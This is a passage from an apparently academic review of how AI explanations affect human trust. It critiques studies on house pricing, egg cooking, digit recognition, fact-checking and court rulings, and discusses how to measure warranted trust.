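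*Metrics for Explainable AI* describes such tasks as a quick way to learn about users' mental models, their ideas of how a system works. It also recommends asking people how confident they are and why they made each prediction. It advises against relying on one method, because people can do well at a task without understanding it. In a 1984 experiment, for instance, people could successfully control a simulated industrial process with a limited or even wrong understanding of it.

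Predicting an AI differs from trusting it. An officer may be nearly certain that the model will refuse self-employed applicants, and distrust it for that reason. A patient may also trust a diagnostic system whose answers she could never predict. In Jacovi and colleagues' account, the purpose of trust is anticipation. Simulatability can therefore indicate whether trust has served its purpose, but only if the person trusts the AI.

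A person can also predict a model's output without knowing whether it is right. A loan officer may know that the model will approve an application but not whether the applicant will repay. Because the test works case by case, it also misses contracts about privacy or about how the model treats groups as a whole.

### Real risk

Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust requires risk, so researchers running experiments on trust have to confirm that participants see both a good outcome and one that is bad for them as real possibilities. They argue that asking people whether they trust an AI with a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

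Few experiments clearly meet this condition. Scharowski and colleagues at least asked participants to rate how risky each video seemed, from 0 to 100. The good chatbot scored 8 for risk, the lowest of the four videos, but received the highest trust rating. If Jacovi and colleagues are right, many of these participants were expressing a good opinion of the chatbot rather than trust in it. Participants rated the car videos much riskier, but the risk was to the people in the videos, and participants received the same payment whatever the car did.

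The simplest way to create risk is to pay people for correct decisions. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, a larger bonus reduced overreliance, so behaviour measured with nothing at stake may not carry over to settings where mistakes matter. But losing 50 cents is far less serious than approving a bad loan or missing a tumour, and researchers cannot ethically expose participants to losses like those. Studying loan officers or doctors at work would involve real risk, but researchers would find it harder to control what the AI does.

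### When nobody knows the right answer

Calibration and both reliance ratios require a correct answer for each case. Raees and Papangelis note that a language model's output often has no correct answer to compare it with, and that people can edit it or use part of it instead of accepting or rejecting the whole. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) raises the same difficulty for personal and moral advice. It studies how people choose among AI advisers whose decisions and reasons match their values to different degrees. These choices show what attracts people to an adviser, but people may simply prefer one that agrees with them.

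One solution is to measure trust in a contract that researchers can check. For example, a researcher can insert a false income figure into a report on an applicant and see whether the officer catches it, whereas nobody can prove that the report is the best possible one. Researchers could also change only the applicant's gender and see whether officers notice when the recommendation changes with it. These methods measure reliance on particular claims or behaviours, but not the overall quality of the advice.

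The test of warrant also requires less knowledge than the ratios. The researcher only has to know that one version of the AI is worse than the other, not the right answer to every question. For example, she could remove half of the documents that a language model searches before it writes advice, confirm with experts that the advice got worse, and see whether users' trust falls. But this method fails too if the experts disagree because they have different values.

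### How often researchers test explanations on people

Many researchers who propose explanation methods never face these problems because they do not test the methods on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database (*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, 2025). Of these, 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people, such as "user evaluation". The researchers read these 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest included such a test, or 0.7% of the 18,254. A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives the number as 126, which also rounds to 0.7%.

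The true share is probably much higher than 0.7%, though still a minority of papers. Suh and colleagues counted the other 18,001 papers as untested without reading them, so they missed any paper that described its experiment in different words or mentioned it only in the main text. They argue that even a tenfold error would leave the figure at 7%. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences evaluated their methods with users. Suh and colleagues' broader search probably includes many papers that only apply existing explanation methods, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.7% and 20%.

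The quality of the 128 tests is also a concern. Thirteen of the papers did not say how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors. A method could pass either test without helping anyone recognise a wrong output.

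## What experiments find about explanations and trust

Researchers who test explanations on people report mixed results. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both explainability and trust in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 1,305 records and kept 90 studies. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218).

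This correlation is weak, with explainability accounting for about 4% of the variation in trust. If it came from experiments in which half the participants saw explanations, a participant who saw them would report more trust than one who didn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract but "weak" in their results.

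### What the average hides

Atf and Lewis calculate that about 78% of the variation among the 90 results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the true correlation in a new study of the same kind would usually fall between about 0.01 and 0.37. The average is therefore a poor guide to any single case, even though it is precise. For example, a bank that adds explanations to its credit model could see almost no change in its officers' trust or a fairly large one.

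It is also unclear what kinds of study went into the average. Atf and Lewis excluded "all qualitative and mixed studies that did not report statistical indicators", yet they write that 30 of their 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. A qualitative study that reported some statistics could have been included, but it is hard to see how interviews would produce a correlation.

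The precision of the average implies about 35,000 participants in total, or nearly 400 per study if each study supplied one correlation. Samples of that size would be very large for interviews and are larger than those in most experiments, so many of the studies were probably questionnaire surveys, in which people rated both how explainable an AI seemed and how much they trusted it. Someone who already likes an AI may rate it highly on both, which would produce a correlation even if no explanation had raised anyone's trust.

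Atf and Lewis checked for publication bias with a funnel plot, a graph that shows whether small studies report different results from large ones. The plot was symmetrical, which is mildly reassuring, but it cannot reveal a bias that affects studies of every size. For example, researchers who find that explanations had no effect on trust may leave trust out of the abstract, and Atf and Lewis's literature search would then miss their papers.

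The average correlation is evidence about the simplest form of the explainability-trust hypothesis, that more explanation goes with more trust. It cannot test Jacovi and colleagues' claim that trust should depend on the AI's trustworthiness, because a reassuring explanation of a bad model would raise the average and an explanation that exposed the model's faults would lower it. Atf and Lewis include research on both "trust enforcement", which uses selective information to instil trust, and "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide.

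Some research suggests that explanations can matter less than who built the system. Cech and Wagner studied a platform in Vienna that showed residents their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation made little difference to users, who trusted the platform largely because they believed researchers, not a company seeking profit, had made it. In Lee and See's terms, users based their trust more on the platform's purpose than on its process.

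### Leaving the decision to the AI

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, 236 people online estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from an AI. Some saw no explanations, and others saw one of three kinds: feature attributions, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. A point counterfactual gave one set of changes to the house that would have lowered the AI's estimate by 50,000. An interval counterfactual gave a range for each change.

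The experiment had three stages:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the AI's estimate and any explanation, gave their own estimate and then learned the true price.
2. For another 20, they guessed both the true price and the AI's estimate before seeing either.
3. For the last 30, they saw only a description of the house and chose whether they or the AI would estimate its price.

People who saw interval counterfactuals made more accurate estimates in the first stage than people who saw no explanations, and they chose the AI more often in the third. Feature attributions and point counterfactuals had no statistically significant effect on either outcome. When the researchers hid three of the ten features of a house, all groups chose the AI more than half the time, and explanations made no significant difference.

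The paper's results don't establish its conclusion that intervals are superior to the other explanations. In the first stage, the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly, and point counterfactuals came close to a significant effect of their own (p = 0.079). The effect of intervals on choosing the AI is also hard to interpret. Taken literally, the published coefficient means that intervals multiplied a person's odds of choosing the AI by about 54. This probably means that many people made the same choice for nearly every house, in which case their 30 decisions provide much less evidence than 30 independent ones would.

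Choosing the AI in the third stage is close to what Ferrario and Loi mean by trust, because participants handed over the decision without seeing the AI's answer. The additional reliance probably helped, since participants tended to make larger errors when they estimated prices themselves than when they left them to the AI. All groups had seen the AI's record on 40 houses, so the intervals seem to have influenced people beyond the effect of the record.

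The intervals made people rely on the AI more, but no group was significantly better than the others at guessing the AI's estimates in the second stage. In Jacovi and colleagues' account, the purpose of trust is to anticipate the AI. The experiment also can't show whether the trust was warranted, because the AI was equally accurate throughout. The paper acknowledges this and recommends varying the AI's accuracy in future experiments.

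### Explanations that contain part of the answer

Another experiment found that explanations improved both performance and trust. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, studied Bayesian optimisation, which searches for a system's best settings by trying some and learning from the results. They asked 213 people to adjust a simulated egg-cooking machine until it produced a perfect soft-boiled egg. The settings included the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude.

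The AI recommended a value for each setting, but some were slightly wrong. Participants had five attempts per egg to correct them. They cooked three eggs without explanations, then three with explanations that showed which settings to adjust, in the form of a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 185 of 639 (29%) | 344 of 639 (54%) |
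| Total score on Körber's trust questionnaire (19 to 95) | 58.6 | 61.2 |
| Statements directly about trust (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Propensity to trust (1 to 5) | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The three formats did not differ significantly in their effects on success or trust, but a study with 71 people per format could miss a small difference.

The improvement in cooking may have come from better instructions rather than a better understanding of the AI. For an ostrich egg, the AI recommended a starting temperature of 32 degrees when the correct value was 34, and the explanation suggested a range of 32 to 34. Participants who saw explanations therefore had better instructions as well as more insight into the search. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's result about ideal reasoners allows for this kind of benefit, because the explanation gave people information they could not have worked out themselves.

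The increase in trust was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation on the total score. Some of it may have come from practice, because everyone cooked without explanations first. Propensity to trust also rose, although it is supposed to be a fairly stable disposition that an explanation of egg settings should hardly affect. This suggests that something more general changed people's answers, such as familiarity with the task or pleasure at doing better. A group that cooked all six eggs without explanations would have shown how much practice contributed.

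Schlicker and colleagues distinguish an AI's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness. In this experiment, the recommended settings were just as inaccurate in the second half as in the first, but the explanations helped people correct them. Whether the higher trust was appropriate therefore depends on whether participants were rating the recommendations alone or together with the explanations.

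### Telling a better model from a worse one

Unlike these two experiments, *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) varied the quality of the AI, which brings it closer to a test of warranted trust. Its 196 participants imagined choosing an AI system for a company and rated models that recognise handwritten digits. The scale ran from 1 to 6, and lower ratings meant more trust.

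All participants first compared two models, one with 99% "test accuracy" and 80% "validation accuracy", the other with 95% and 90%. They trusted the second model more (2.37 compared with 2.95), which Newen and colleagues count as the right choice because the first may have memorised its data. That reasoning works only if "test accuracy" was measured on data the model had already seen. The term usually refers to accuracy on new data, in which case the first model might be better.

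About half of the participants then compared two more models using a visual explanation. It had a global view, which mapped where a model was uncertain across the whole dataset, and a local view, which showed individual digits that the model had marked as certain or uncertain. The two models had the same accuracy figures, but one was uncertain about far more of the data. It also marked clearly written digits as uncertain and badly written ones as certain. Participants trusted this model less (3.51 compared with 2.91).

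This result supports Jacovi and colleagues' view that explanations can cause warranted distrust, because the explanation revealed a difference that the accuracy figures did not. But people may have relied on a poor cue to notice the difference. Of the 85 who said how they decided, 36 looked mainly at the number of uncertain points and 29 at whether the labels on individual digits made sense. Counting uncertain points favours any highly confident model, so many of the same people might have preferred the worse model if it had been overconfident.

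Newen and colleagues say that trust should ideally match or nearly match the model's trustworthiness, but they consider this practically impossible to verify. They tested only whether people trusted the better model more. Their test is closer to what Lee and See call resolution than to what they call calibration, and it doesn't show whether participants trusted either model too much.

The study also used a standard trust questionnaire to compare people who saw the visual explanation with people who saw only accuracy figures. The two groups' trust scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.933). The group with the visual explanation seemed more mistrustful, and Newen and colleagues call this difference significant, but its p-value of 0.070 is above their own threshold of 0.05. The questionnaire's statements were about the explanation instead of the AI, for example "this explanation is reliable".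 The questionnaire therefore doesn't show whether the visual explanation made people trust the models more, since a loan officer, for example, may think highly of an explanation because it shows her that the credit model is bad.

### Explanations alongside evidence

When people can examine the evidence behind an AI's answer, an explanation may affect what they check without affecting their trust. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people judged a language model's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as its construction used. The model was wrong about half of them. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or say it needed more research, and they could open two documents the model had used.

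One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage.

| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Explanations had no significant effect on trust ratings or on how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong. But people who saw explanations were much less likely to open all the evidence. If trust is anti-monitoring, this could count as an increase in trust, since participants did less checking of one kind. On the belief-based accounts, trust did not change. Ferrario and Loi could reply that participants were still monitoring the AI by reading the explanation instead of a document.

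Checking less did not clearly make participants' decisions worse, so the explanations may have worked as useful summaries, but only if they described the documents accurately. Some participants said they had spotted errors in the AI's reasoning by comparing the explanations with the documents. Users would lose that safeguard if designers replaced the documents with explanations.

The researchers hid the documents' sources, and participants looked for other signs of reliability. Some trusted documents more if they contained statistics, although statistics can be false. This resembles the shortcuts in Liao and Sundar's model, and it means evidence can mislead people in some of the same ways as explanations.

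The experiment is weaker evidence on whether trust predicts reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports an overall correlation of 0.425 between trust ratings and reliance, but a negative correlation within each of the three groups. For both to be true, the groups would have to differ greatly in trust and in reliance, and the paper found no significant differences in either. Either the overall correlation or the within-group correlations probably have the wrong sign, so neither is strong evidence.

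### People affected by a decision

The largest increase in trust comes from a study of people who would be subject to an AI's recommendation rather than use it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from an AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation, according to the UCD Smurfit School press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

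| Average on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

These changes are substantial, but people who received explanations still scored near the middle of the trust scale and were slightly more inclined to appeal than not. The researchers conclude that explanations build trust by making the process seem fair. Feeling respected was the strongest influence, accounting for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust.

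If respect matters this much, the participants may have mainly trusted the court rather than the AI. Knowles and colleagues distinguish trust in a technology from trust in the organisation that uses it. The court's willingness to explain itself is some evidence about the court but very little about whether the AI is accurate. An empty explanation in respectful language might have had much the same effect, as with the placebic reasons in Ellen Langer's copier experiment. The researchers could test this by giving another group a courteous letter that contained no information about the AI.

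Earlier research on courts also focused on fairness. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, discusses a "human-AI fairness gap" as an obstacle to robot judges, and how to offset it. Closing such a gap may make rulings more acceptable, but a ruling that seems fair can still be wrong.

The fall in the intention to appeal matters because an appeal is one of the few ways the subject of a decision can have it checked. An explanation that discourages an appeal saves time and money if the ruling was correct, but leaves the error in place if it was wrong. Participants imagined an unfavourable ruling, not specifically a wrong one, so the study cannot separate these cases. It supports the claim that explanations raise trust, but cannot test whether that trust is warranted or whether people would appeal in the right cases.

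### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what they measured and in what people without explanations had to go on.

| Experiment | What people without explanations had | Effect of explanations on trust ratings | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (*Improving understanding and trust in AI*) | The AI's estimates and the true prices | Not measured | People left more decisions to the AI, but only with intervals |
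| Eggs (Chakraborty and colleagues) | The AI's recommended settings | Small increase | Many more perfect eggs |
| Digits (Newen and colleagues) | Accuracy figures | No significant difference in trust in the explanation | Not measured |
| Factual claims (*Show me the evidence*) | The verdict, its certainty and the evidence | No significant difference | Same use of verdicts, less checking of evidence |
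| Court ruling (UCD Smurfit School) | The ruling | Large increase | Not measured, but people intended to appeal less |

Part of the disagreement comes from treating attitude and behaviour as the same thing. The house-price paper infers trust from people's choices, while the court study relies on what people said about an imagined event. Either result could be right without supporting the other. Participants might have left more house prices to the AI because they had lost confidence in themselves, and a real litigant with money at stake might appeal regardless of the court's explanation.

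A study in which the AI is often wrong might find no average change in trust even if the explanations work well, because good explanations lower people's confidence in wrong answers. This does not account for the result with factual claims, where explanations had no significant effect on people's use of either right or wrong verdicts. It may partly account for why trust rose only slightly among the egg cooks, who could see that the AI's settings needed correcting for every egg.

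Atf and Lewis cite a study by Ayoub and colleagues of a model that checked claims about COVID-19. Explanations increased trust in the model more for false claims than for true ones, and Atf and Lewis see a danger that people will rely on false information. But if the model correctly labelled those claims as false, people were right to trust it, so the danger arises only when the model's label is wrong.

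Task difficulty affects the results because it changes how easily people can manage without the explanation or the AI. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, a highlighted path reduced overreliance only in large mazes, where checking the AI's answer without the highlighting took the most effort. In the house-price experiment, when the researchers hid some features, people in every group turned to the AI for most houses, and having seen explanations earlier no longer made a difference. A harder task can therefore make explanations more useful to people who want to check the AI, or make people so dependent on the AI that explanations no longer affect their choices.

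The effect of expertise is harder to assess because most of the participants were laypeople. In the egg study, nearly three-quarters of participants said they cooked often, but this would hardly help them judge the thermal properties of an emu egg. In the study of digits, most people without a background in AI did not know how such a system learns, and they were uncomfortable with both the accuracy figures and the visual explanation. The effect of interval counterfactuals remained after the researchers accounted for people's experience with AI and with buying houses. These results don't show how professionals would respond, but in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, even doctors made less accurate decisions when they always saw supporting explanations than when they saw none.

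The information available to the comparison group may matter as much as any of these. In the court study, people who received no explanation knew almost nothing about how the AI worked, and explanations increased trust a great deal. People who judged factual claims without an explanation could read the evidence, and adding an explanation made no significant difference to trust. The egg cooks do not fit this pattern well, since they also began with very little information but their trust rose only slightly. The five experiments also used different tasks and measures, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of this information. A single experiment could do so by giving some people no information, some a tested accuracy figure and some the underlying evidence, then adding the same explanation for half of each group.
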